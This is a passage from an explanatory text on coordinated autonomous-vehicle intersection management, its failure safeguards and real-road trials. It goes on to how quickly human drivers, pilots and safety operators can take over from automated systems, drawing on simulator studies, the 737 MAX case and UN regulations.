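4. **Crossing.** The car must arrive on time and follow the plan. If it can't, it cancels and asks again. No car may enter without a reservation.

A car whose request is refused slows down and repeats it after up to half a second. The manager gives priority to the first car in each lane, because cars further back could otherwise keep booking the space the first one needs to get moving.

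Dividing the intersection into tiles lets several cars use it at once. A 5-metre car crossing a 20-metre intersection at 20 metres per second is inside it for 1.25 seconds, but covers any one 2.5-metre tile for less than 0.4 seconds. A car coming from the side can use that tile immediately afterwards, so the two may miss each other by a fraction of a second.

Cars never arrive exactly on time, so the manager adds buffers. A static buffer treats the car as slightly larger than it is. A time buffer keeps each tile free for a short period before and after the car is expected to cross it, so the protected space grows with speed. A quarter of a second protects 5 metres in front of and behind a car travelling at 20 metres per second, but only 1.25 metres at 5 metres per second. Dresner and Stone combine the two because a time buffer doesn't protect a car that drifts sideways. They also use a longer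 time buffer on the tiles at the edge of the intersection, since a car leaving at full speed might otherwise run into one that has just turned slowly into the same lane.

Safety buffers reduce the intersection's capacity. In the example above, a quarter-second buffer makes each tile unavailable to other cars for nearly 0.9 seconds instead of 0.4.

In simulations with three lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 90 kilometres per hour, the average delay per car at the intersection was at most about 0.35 seconds. Dresner and Stone concluded that reservations could cut delays to about a hundredth of those at traffic lights.

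### What scheduling gains, and what quick reactions gain

Tachet, Santi and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems*, analysed the idea mathematically and found a smaller advantage for simple reservations. They started with two crossing single-lane roads where cars arrive at random. A car can follow another from the same road fairly closely, but must stay a full stopping distance from one on the other road. They compared a fixed-cycle traffic light with two ways of allocating slots. One serves cars in the order they request slots, and the other lets cars from the same road through in groups.

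Grouping roughly doubles the capacity of the traffic light, while first come, first served barely improves on it. The difference in average delay is much larger:

| Cars arriving per second | Traffic light | First come, first served | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.5 s | 1.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.4 | 10.1 s | 2.1 s | 1.6 s |
| 0.49 | 99.8 s | 5.1 s | 2.6 s |

The traffic light's delay in the last row is so long because 0.49 cars per second is near the light's capacity, where queues grow very quickly. In lighter traffic the saving is only a few seconds. First come, first served has a similar capacity to the light but much shorter delays, because nobody waits at a red light while the other road is empty. Waits also become more predictable. At 0.49 cars per second, the standard deviation of the delay is 87 seconds with the light and less than 2 seconds with grouping.

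Grouping cars from the same road raises capacity because switching between roads takes time, about 1.5 seconds per switch in this analysis. If cars from the same road can enter one second apart, cars from different roads need about 2.5 seconds between them. When the roads are equally busy and cars arrive in random order, half of the intervals are of each length, and 0.58 cars cross per second. If the manager lets ten cars through from one road before switching, they take 11.5 seconds, or 0.87 cars per second. As the groups get larger, the rate approaches one car per second, the same as on a road with no intersection. A traffic light loses 5 to 8 seconds at each switch, so it needs long green lights to be efficient, and drivers on the other road have to wait.

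Tachet and colleagues used the same safety distances for all the systems, so this gain comes entirely from planning arrivals in advance, not from quicker reactions. They compare the method to the slots airports give aircraft, whose pilots react no faster than drivers. Carlo Ratti, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the system moves control from streams of traffic to individual vehicles.

Quicker reactions would also help, because cars could follow each other more closely. If quicker reactions cut both intervals in my example by 0.2 seconds, groups of ten would cross at 1.06 cars per second instead of 0.87. But following more closely also gets cars through an ordinary green light faster, so this gain doesn't depend on removing the lights.

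Safety margins probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. Tachet's group kept cars on crossing paths a stopping distance apart, while Dresner and Stone let them pass much closer, relying on every car to follow its plan.

First come, first served can also perform worse than traffic lights. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (Zhong, Nejad and Lee, 2020), a review of the research, describes a simulated main road on which traffic lights did better in all but light traffic. One reason is that a single car from a side street can break up a stream of cars on the main road. But when the same researchers simulated all of downtown Austin, reservations cut travel time by more than half, apparently because drivers could spread out over parallel streets.

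The review also found that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and that none of the studies set a deadline for calculating the schedule. One method took up to five minutes to find the best paths for four vehicles, in which time a car approaching at 20 metres per second would travel 6 kilometres. Its designers later simplified the method enough to run in real time.

### When one car stops

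Cars in Dresner and Stone's system have to ignore other vehicles that they detect inside the intersection, because their sensors would register a planned near miss as an imminent collision, and a car that braked for it would break its own reservation. If there is a crash, a car with working sensors may therefore drive into the wreck.

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated crashes at intersections without traffic lights. They picked a random point in the intersection and stopped the first car to reach that point's horizontal or vertical coordinate. Any car that touched a crashed car also stopped. The simulation then ran for another 60 seconds. Traffic was heavy, with ten vehicles arriving per second at an intersection with six lanes in each of the four directions, and five per second at one with three lanes in each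 direction.

In the tests, the intersection manager had two safeguards. It could stop granting reservations, and it could broadcast a warning. A warned car that had not yet entered would stop if it could, even if it held a reservation. Cars already inside would start using their sensors again, but brake only if they detected an imminent collision. Stopping them all would have been more dangerous, because cars that could have cleared the intersection would have become obstacles.

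The table gives the average number of crashed vehicles, including the one that stopped first.

| Safeguards | Three lanes in each direction | Six lanes in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Manager stops granting reservations | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Manager also warns cars, and 60 per cent receive the warning | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Manager also warns cars, and all receive the warning | 1.4 | 1.8 |

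Without safeguards, cars kept driving into the wreckage until it filled the larger intersection and stuck out into the approach lanes. Cars were still crashing a minute later. With safeguards, no collision happened more than 15 seconds after the first car stopped.

Refusing new reservations does nothing for the first three seconds or so, because the cars that arrive in that time are too close to stop or already hold reservations, which the manager can't revoke. The warning helps almost at once. To estimate the damage, Dresner and Stone added up the squares of the speeds at which cars collided. Refusing reservations cut this total by a factor of more than 25, and warning every car roughly halved what remained.

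These results assume that the manager learns of the crash instantly. Dresner and Stone suggest that a device like an airbag trigger could send the signal, and acknowledge that roadside cameras would probably be slower. If detection took two seconds, another 20 vehicles would arrive at the larger intersection while the manager was still granting them reservations. The simulation also covers only one kind of failure, a car that stops dead. A car with a stuck accelerator or jammed steering might hit others in different ways.

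#### Whether total safety would still improve

Dresner and Stone argue that roads would be safer even if each crash involved more vehicles, because crashes would be much rarer. They assume, in favour of today's intersections, that a crash now involves only one vehicle. With reservations and no warnings, a crash would involve 3.2 on average, so fewer vehicles would crash in total if crashes became at least 70 per cent less frequent. A report they cite attributes more than 95 per cent of crashes to driver error. If automation eliminated all of those, the remaining 5 per cent would involve 5 × 3.2 = 16 vehicles for every 100 that crash today, a reduction of more than 80 per cent.

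The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that automated drivers make no errors. A more realistic figure might be the 68 per cent reduction in police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo's cars. At 3.2 vehicles per crash, that would leave the total about where it is now, and at 1.8 it would fall by more than 40 per cent. The comparison is loose, since Waymo's cars drive on ordinary streets with ordinary gaps, but it shows how much depends on the safeguards. Without safeguards, crashes at the larger intersection would have to become about 99 per cent less frequent to keep the total from rising.

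### Planning an escape before entering

After a crash, cars already inside the intersection have to avoid the wreck and each other without knowing what the others will do, even if no new cars enter. *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Au, Fok and colleagues, 2012) proposed planning their evasive maneuvers in advance.

Before confirming a reservation, the manager simulates a list of mechanical failures, such as a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator or a loss of power, at every moment of the car's crossing. For each one, it looks for a plan that keeps all the other cars from colliding. A car may continue along its path, or steer in one of seven directions and brake as hard as it can. The manager then reserves the tiles needed for these escapes as well as for the crossing. Several plans can share the same tiles, because only one of them will be used. If the manager can't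 find a plan for every listed failure, it refuses the car entry.

Suppose a car loses power in the middle of the intersection. Under the plan, the car behind it might turn right while two others keep going. If all of them braked instead, they might slide into each other, and if each chose its own way out, two might choose the same one.

The method protects cars only after the plan starts, so a car very close behind the failed one may still hit it. Au and colleagues assume that crashed cars stop within a small circle around the point of impact. The manager must also detect the failure within a fixed time, and the method cannot handle two failures at nearly the same moment or any failure not on its list. They see no general way to prevent every collision except letting in one vehicle at a time, which would give up most of the benefit of reservations.

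The search can also become slow. With eight options per car, five cars have about 33,000 possible combinations and ten have more than a billion, although the manager can often stop at the first plan that works. Reserving room for escapes must also reduce the intersection's capacity, but the researchers left measuring the reduction to later work.

A demonstration of the method used two miniature robots built on remote-controlled cars. One robot cut its motors partway across and reported the failure. The manager then sent the other robot a command to turn left, and it did so without hitting the first. The demonstration shows that the messages and the manoeuvre work, but it did not test the harder task of detecting a breakdown, because the failing robot reported its own.

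### Tests with real cars

Researchers in Germany have since tested coordinated crossings on public roads. Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*, used three prototype automated cars at a T-junction without traffic lights in Ulm. Cameras, radar and laser scanners at the roadside tracked the traffic. A nearby computer sent each test car a time window for crossing, over a mobile network with a delay of about 15 milliseconds. The cars planned their own movements and checked that they could safely cross within their time windows.

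The test repeated one situation, in which a car on the main road had the right of way, a second wanted to turn left across its path, and a third wanted to join from the side road. The team drove this five times under the normal rules and 32 times with one of two coordinating programs. When the main-road car gave way, it rarely lost more than 2 seconds, and the other two each saved about 7. As in the work of Tachet's group, the benefit came from changing the order of the cars, and none of the three had to react unusually quickly.

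The surrounding traffic was real, so the computer also had to allow for human drivers, whom it could not instruct, without knowing which way they would turn. It did not account for pedestrians or cyclists. Klimke and colleagues did not measure how dangerous the manoeuvres on the road were, because the cars' control software was not yet tuned to meet the time windows exactly. In simulations with only automated cars, the more efficient of the two programs often left very small gaps. In 35 per cent of situations, one car entered a shared part of the junction less than a second after another had left it, compared with 4 per cent when the cars followed the ordinary rules.

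A later test in Braunschweig gave the roadside computer more control. *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)*, a paper by Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues presented in June 2026, describes two research cars that followed complete paths calculated at the roadside, in ordinary traffic at a large intersection. Each car checked the path it received before following it, and kept a backup of its own in case the radio link failed. The median delay between a car sending its position and receiving a path was 49 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 0.7 metres. No messages were lost while the car was in the managed area, and the safety drivers did not notice when control passed to the roadside computer or back.

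The traffic lights at Braunschweig stayed on, and the cars had to obey them. The researchers tested only in favourable conditions, without very heavy traffic, sudden obstructions or deliberate radio failures. The test shows that a roadside computer can steer cars through a real intersection, but the researchers could not compare the results with uncoordinated driving, so they could not show that this saves time or prevents crashes.

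Neither test comes close to showing that a city could switch off the lights at a busy intersection. The junction in Ulm never had lights, and its three cars crossed with ordinary traffic, whereas Dresner and Stone's larger intersection handled ten vehicles a second. Engineers would first have to show that the system can handle dense traffic, a car that breaks down halfway across and a radio link that fails at a bad moment. The system would also have to accommodate everyone who is not in an automated car.

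### Pedestrians and human drivers

People on foot don't send reservation requests. Dresner and Stone suggest a push button, which would notify the manager that somebody is waiting and light a crossing signal long enough for them to cross. A road with six lanes in each direction is about 42 metres wide, and someone walking at 1.2 metres per second takes 35 seconds to cross it. In that time, 350 vehicles would arrive at Dresner and Stone's intersection. The manager could still use tiles away from the crossing, but every car entering or leaving by that road would have to wait. A central island would let people cross in two stages and shorten each interruption.

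A pedestrian who steps out without pressing the button is a harder problem. The car should brake, but doing so breaks its reservation, and other cars may be about to use the tiles where it stops. The manager could leave enough space for such stops, as Tachet's group did between crossing cars, but this would reduce capacity. It could also predict what pedestrians will do. At Braunschweig, the software assumed that they keep walking at the same speed in the same direction, which is often wrong for a child.

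Dresner and Stone keep the traffic lights for human drivers. When a lane has a green light, the intersection manager reserves every tile that a driver from that lane could use. Automated cars may pass a red light if they have reserved a path through the remaining tiles. With many human drivers on the road, this works hardly any better than ordinary lights. When only 5 per cent of drivers are human, the manager can give a green light to one lane at a time and leave most of the intersection to automated cars. The average delay then falls sharply, but in light traffic human drivers wait longer than they would at an ordinary signal, so a city would be making them worse off to benefit everyone else.

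In mixed traffic with 5 per cent human drivers and no safeguards, one stopped car led to an average of 49 crashed vehicles at the larger intersection, compared with 91 when all the cars were automated. The mixed traffic was only a third as heavy, which may explain much of the difference, but the manager also left more room, and the simulated human drivers did not drive blindly into the intersection.

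A group at North Carolina State University has proposed a fourth signal colour, the "white phase". When enough automated cars are near an intersection to coordinate the traffic together, the light turns white and human drivers follow the vehicle in front, stopping and going when it does. When there are too few automated cars, the signal returns to red, amber and green.

Human drivers would not need to know about reservations. But the rule works only when there is an automated car further ahead for them to follow, and the system has to allow for their reaction times. A driver who takes 1.25 seconds to respond to brake lights travels 17 metres in that time at 50 kilometres per hour. The white phase lets human drivers share an intersection with automated cars, but it adds a colour to the traffic light rather than removing the light.

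### Lost messages

A lost message should cause a delay but not a collision. If a request is lost, the car receives no confirmation and doesn't enter. If the confirmation is lost, the car still doesn't enter and sends another request. The manager treats every confirmation it sends as received, so it keeps the original tiles reserved even though the car doesn't use them. Dresner and Stone assume that messages carry digital signatures, so that a car can detect a corrupted one.

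This rule protects cars that have not yet entered the intersection. A car already inside when the link fails can complete its planned crossing, but it can't receive a warning if another car breaks down.

If the manager fails, every car has to stop outside the intersection. That is safe for the intersection but may block the surrounding streets, including for ambulances. Zhong and colleagues call this single point of failure the main concern about central control. Some designs avoid it by having the cars set the order among themselves, although this requires more communication between them. Ordinary traffic lights also fail. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, driverless cars stalled at dark signals. Human drivers can usually work out whose turn it is or follow a police officer's gestures, but a car that may not enter without a reservation needs a separate rule for outages.

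### Who goes first

Traffic lights already give some vehicles priority, for example through a longer green light for a main road. A reservation system can set priority for each vehicle, so somebody has to choose the rule that decides which vehicles go first.

Serving cars in order of request treats an ambulance like any other vehicle, so Dresner and Stone add a rule for emergencies. While an ambulance is approaching, the manager grants reservations only to vehicles in the ambulance's lane, because the cars ahead would block the ambulance if only it had a reservation. Dresner and Stone point out that the system would need some kind of secret key to stop ordinary cars from posing as emergency vehicles.

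A manager can also choose the order that minimizes total delay. Grouping cars does roughly this, but it may make a car on a quiet road wait while a long group passes on a busy one. Tachet's method limits the size of each group so that cars on the quiet road get a turn.

A more controversial option is to sell the slots. *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) examines a design in which each car's software bids for the tiles it needs and the manager accepts the best combination of bids. In simulations, people who paid more waited less, but even those with unlimited budgets could be delayed, because a car may be stuck behind one that bid less. At a single intersection, the average delay was longer than with first come, first served, because the manager chose the highest bids instead of letting through as many cars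 as possible.

Across a whole network, prices can also steer drivers away from crowded intersections. The manager changes its minimum price according to

**new price = old price × (1 + excess demand / capacity)**

Suppose the minimum price to cross from a road is 10 cents and 20 cars can cross. If 25 cars want to cross, the price rises to 12.5 cents, and if only 15 do, it falls to 7.5 cents. In a simulation based on Madrid's main roads, adjusting prices this way led to shorter average travel times than first come, first served, and drivers who paid more still waited less.

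Letting richer people cross first on a public road may be unfair even if the average is lower. Santos and colleagues analyse the idea under Spanish law and conclude that both the law and the system would have to change before anyone could use it. A city would still have to choose which of these rules to adopt, even though a faster computer can carry out any of them.

### What is left for people to do

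At 20 metres per second, a car takes about 2.4 seconds to cross an intersection 42 metres wide, and a surprised driver needs 1.5 seconds just to begin braking. A live monitor would also struggle to recognise real danger, because planned near misses look as alarming to a person as they do in sensor data. Someone who grabbed the controls to avoid one might cause a crash. Bainbridge thought that people could at least judge whether a machine's decisions look acceptable, but that judgement is unreliable at an intersection where even correct decisions look wrong.

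The pile-up after a first crash takes longer. Without safeguards, cars were still colliding after a minute, so a person watching a camera could have closed the intersection in time to spare some cars. An automatic stop works much better because it acts before dozens of cars have crashed. A person with a stop button is still a useful backup if the manager fails to detect the crash.

Reopening the intersection allows more time but needs more judgement, and Dresner and Stone left this step to future work. Someone has to check that injured people, wreckage and spilled oil are off the road before the manager grants reservations again, and rescuers need to know that no car will enter while they are working.

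Most of the other human tasks come before any car arrives. Engineers have to decide how large the buffers should be and which failures the manager must plan an escape for. Public officials have to decide who gets priority and how long pedestrians should wait. Inspectors have to check brakes and tyres more carefully than they do now, because mechanical faults would cause a larger share of the remaining crashes. They also have to check that each car can brake and accelerate at the rates given in its requests, because the manager uses those figures to simulate the crossing.

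People can also look for errors that have not yet caused a crash. A car whose clock or brakes are slightly off may arrive a tenth of a second late at every intersection, and the buffers will hide the fault. If the manager records planned and actual arrival times, an engineer who checks them weekly can find that car and take it off the road.

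## People in the vehicle as monitors

An engineer can take all day to check a week of records for late arrivals, but a person monitoring a car from inside it has only seconds, and spends some of them getting ready to drive.

Suppose a driver is reading a message while an automated system drives along a motorway, and the car chimes to signal that the driver must take over. The driver has to notice the chime, look up, and work out where the other vehicles are and what the car can't handle. Then the driver has to choose between braking and steering, get hands and feet to the controls, and use them smoothly enough to avoid causing a new danger. The surprised drivers in Green's review took about 1.5 seconds to brake, but they were already driving and knew what was around them.

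### How long drivers take to respond

Most of the evidence on takeovers comes from driving simulators. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Only five of the experiments used real cars. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, measured from the car's request, or from a road event that called for action, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels 98 metres in that time.

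The experiments produced 520 averages, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers didn't have to hurry. Individual drivers vary more than the averages do, because each average combines the fastest and slowest people in its group.

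Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 s shorter |

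The figures for closed eyes and audible requests come from five or fewer experiments each.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a slow takeover may only mean that the driver checked the mirrors first. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covered 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Urgency shortened takeovers in the first analysis but lengthened them in this one, so its effect probably depends on how researchers define an urgent request.

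The 2.72-second average may be too low for an owner who has to take over from the car only once a month. Most of the experiments tested each person more than once, and people get faster with practice. The averages also leave out anyone who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on these extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results can't show how much time would be safe.

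In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) let 24 people sleep in a simulator for up to an hour, then woke them and gave them 30 seconds to take over. Drivers made more errors after waking from deeper sleep, even though their hearts were beating faster. The participants had slept only about four hours the night before, so the results may exaggerate the effect of an ordinary nap.

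### From touching the controls to driving well

In most experiments, the takeover time ends when the driver takes hold of the wheel, but the driver may not yet be in proper control. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, recorded the eyes, arm muscles and steering of 15 drivers who had to swerve around an obstacle. The drivers barely steered in the first second after the request to take over, steered too far between about two and six seconds, and became steady only after about six. These times are rough because the study had so few drivers.

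Understanding the traffic can take longer still. Studies have found that drivers need 3 to 20 seconds to regain awareness of their situation, according to the British Department for Transport's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*. IOTA's *DfT concern over 10-second rule for all-lane keeping systems* (2025) reports that in the department's own experiment, people using mobile phones often kept using them even as they began to drive, so timing when they took over would not reveal that they were still distracted.

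In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) tested whether drivers could take over without crashing. Participants read a text for about six minutes while a simulated car drove itself at 110 kilometres per hour. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary one eight seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and after three seconds the nearer one entered the driver's blind spot. Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 crashed, mostly into that car.

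The drivers had enough time to stop. At that speed, a car travels 244 metres in eight seconds. A driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond and then braked at 8 m/s² would have stopped after about 142 metres, more than 100 metres short of the limit. Many of those who crashed had chosen to change lanes without knowing what was beside them. Most of the successful drivers stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass. They also remembered the surrounding traffic better afterwards. The researchers chose this scenario because it had split drivers roughly in half before, so its crash rate is a poor guide to ordinary takeovers.

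The type of hazard also affects how long the manoeuvre takes. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), 38 drivers took over in a simulator to avoid either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or a crashed car in one lane. After first touching the controls, they took about 15 seconds to get clear of the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to get clear of the car. A conversation or a memory task beforehand made no significant difference. Some of the extra time may have been sensible caution, since the pedestrian was harder to predict.

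In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) measured how much time drivers need after they take control. In a simulator, 57 people approached a collision at 100 kilometres per hour, with seven seconds' warning. Safety and comfort were best when drivers had about five or six seconds left after taking control. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, so an average driver would need eight or nine seconds' warning, and a slower driver would need more. Heavier traffic led to harder braking and smaller safety margins, even with the same warning.

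### Watching a car that rarely needs help

Drivers who use driver assistance should need less time, because they are supposed to be watching the road already. But they have to keep watching when almost nothing goes wrong, and Bainbridge thought people could do that for only about half an hour.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had participants watch for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, the participants detected fewer hazards and reacted to them more slowly. They also found the task stressful. So boredom is only part of the problem, because watching takes effort even when the person has no driving to do.

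Drivers' habits also change over weeks. Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety lent cars to 20 volunteers for *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021). Drivers with a system that both steered and controlled speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as when they first got the car. These signs included using a phone and taking both hands off the wheel. Only some of the volunteers had that system, so the size of the change is uncertain.

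Crash records suggest that some drivers miss hazards they had plenty of time to see. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it listed 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. In 19 of those crashes, the hazard had been visible for ten seconds or more. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 139 metres in five seconds, enough for a surprised driver to react and stop with about 50 metres left. An investigation of crashes doesn't count the times when drivers intervened successfully, so these figures can't give a failure rate.

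A warning from the car may come too late for a distracted driver to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars reached the limits of their steering systems and drifted out of their lanes. One car signaled the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before, so only someone who was already watching could have responded in time.

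#### What a camera can check

Many cars monitor a driver's attention by checking whether the driver is moving the steering wheel. A driver can satisfy that check with one hand while looking at a phone. A camera aimed at the driver's face can detect where the driver is looking, so it can warn earlier. When the American Automobile Association tested four cars in 2022, those with cameras warned a driver who was looking down with hands off the wheel about 50 seconds sooner, on average, than those that monitored the wheel. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels nearly 1.4 kilometres in 50 seconds.

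A camera that watches the driver shortens the time they take to notice a problem, which is often the longest part of a failed takeover. It does much less to shorten the time they take to understand the problem and decide what to do. *When Context Dominates* points out that physiological signals can reveal a change in a driver's readiness when visible behaviour stays the same, so a camera may miss somebody who is facing the road but thinking about something else. A camera that warns drivers every time they check a mirror can also annoy them into finding ways around it.

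### The reaction time assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers have also overestimated how quickly airline pilots would respond, even though pilots have far more training than motorists. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

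Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and correct it with the ordinary controls. Federal guidance allowed four seconds for their response, according to the US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020). The committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

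In its final form, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot who responded after four seconds would have had about 1.1 degrees to undo. After ten seconds, MCAS would have finished its full movement. It could also start again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting it.

Besides the moving stabiliser, the crews had to deal with other warnings set off by the faulty sensor. The control column vibrated to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. In a 2019 report on the assumptions behind the assessment, the NTSB said that Boeing had tested pilots' responses by triggering the stabiliser movement without simulating the sensor fault, so the test pilots did not face the other warnings.

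*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) reports that pilots moving from earlier 737s did not have to train for the change, and that neither they nor their airlines knew the software existed. They learned of it after the first crash, when Boeing and the regulator published instructions. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser, as those instructions advised, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand.

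The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely. Some pilots therefore had enough time to respond, but a safety assessment has to allow for pilots who take longer or choose differently.

The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, make Boeing repeat its assessments, taking into account all the alarms a fault could set off. Where pilots might not respond as assumed, Boeing should change the design, the procedures or the training. The NTSB also asked the FAA to check other airliners for the same assumption and to work with specialists in human behaviour to develop better ways of testing such assumptions. It also asked the FAA to require displays that help pilots find the cause when several alarms go off at once.

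A car maker could make the same mistake by timing drivers' responses to a single chime in a quiet simulator. A real fault might also blank the display, disturb the steering and set off other warnings.

### Rules for drivers who must take over

UN Regulation 157 lets the driver stop watching the road on certain motorways while an automated system drives. When the system is reaching its limits, it signals the driver to take over and normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to bring the car to a stop. At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed now permitted, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds.

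The system has to keep driving during those ten seconds and brake for sudden hazards by itself. In most takeover experiments, by contrast, the car hits something if the driver does nothing. If nobody responds, the system must reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. It may begin stopping immediately if a serious fault means it can't wait. It also has to check that the driver is belted in and awake enough to respond, which rules out the naps that Tomzig and colleagues studied.

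In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) recommend giving drivers five or six seconds after they respond to a request to take control. A ten-second transition period allows for this if the driver responds within four or five seconds. *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control* found that drivers had to begin within a few seconds to succeed, even when they had more time. Liang and colleagues argue that the car should set the period according to the driver and the traffic. They also warn against making it too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

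UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires cars with driver assistance to monitor whether the driver stays engaged, for instance by checking the driver's hands and eyes, and to give increasingly strong warnings if the driver does not. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. Drivers are supposed to stay engaged the whole time, so the regulation sets no period for them to return to the task.

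Driving systems that the driver must supervise are spreading faster than those that let the driver look away. S&P Global (2026) attributes this to liability, because the manufacturer becomes liable once the driver no longer has to watch. Some manufacturers have also paused their "eyes off" systems because of high costs and limited demand. Many new cars therefore do most of the driving but leave the driver to catch their errors, which is the monitoring task that people find hardest.

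Robotaxi companies have mostly done the opposite. Waymo carries passengers with no employee on board, and Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car but not steer it. Tesla began offering some rides without an employee in the car in January 2026. Companies still put trained people behind the wheel when they test new software or prepare to serve a new city.

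### Trained operators who act early

These operators are the best argument for a monitor in the vehicle, because they can act before an emergency. Suppose a test car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour normally starts to slow down 60 metres before a red light. If it is 50 metres away and still at full speed, an operator who knows the car has reason to brake. The car needs 12 metres to stop under hard braking, which leaves the operator 2.7 seconds to react. An operator who waits until the car is 20 metres away has only 0.6 seconds.

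Test operators also respond quickly when they have to. Liang and colleagues' review cites 1,143 takeovers from four companies' vehicles, first collected by Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi. The companies' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. The comparison slightly favors the operators, because watching the road was their job, while many people in the experiments were reading or using a phone. It also covers only reactions, so it doesn't show how often operators acted before a situation became urgent.

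Waymo's test driving gives better evidence of what operators prevent. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), by Matthew Schwall and colleagues at the company, covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, all but 65,000 of them with a trained operator at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo could simulate what would have happened otherwise. The cars were in 18 actual collisions or lesser contacts. If the simulations are right, the operators prevented another 29.

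That is a substantial benefit, although none of the 47 would likely have caused life-threatening injuries. Waymo ran the simulations itself and had to guess how other road users would have behaved. Operators may also have caused some contacts by the way they took over.

Private drivers of assisted cars also intervene without waiting for a request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings from 364 drivers on real roads and reviewed 6,206 takeovers, leaving out those made to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, typically by only 0.08 seconds. In many cars, pressing the brake switches the system off, so the order of events is weak evidence of whether the driver spotted trouble early.

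The distance to the car ahead is more informative. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of them, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

This doesn't prove that they braked too late. Wang and Zhou show that the time to collision changes each second by

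**−1 + sb/c²**

where s is the gap, c is the speed at which it is closing, and b is how much harder the driver's car is braking than the one ahead. Suppose the gap is 40 metres and is closing at 10 metres per second. If the driver brakes 2 m/s² harder than the car ahead, the result is −0.2, so the time to collision is still falling. But the gap stops closing after five seconds, with 15 metres left. Braking takes time to work, which is a good reason to start early.

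Some drivers had little choice but to brake late and hard. Wang and Zhou examined 749 of the more dangerous cases, and in 43 per cent of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In about 30 per cent of those, the vehicle was plainly visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded data, so a person watching the road could see what the system apparently had not registered. But the recordings contain only takeovers, so they leave out drivers who never noticed a problem.

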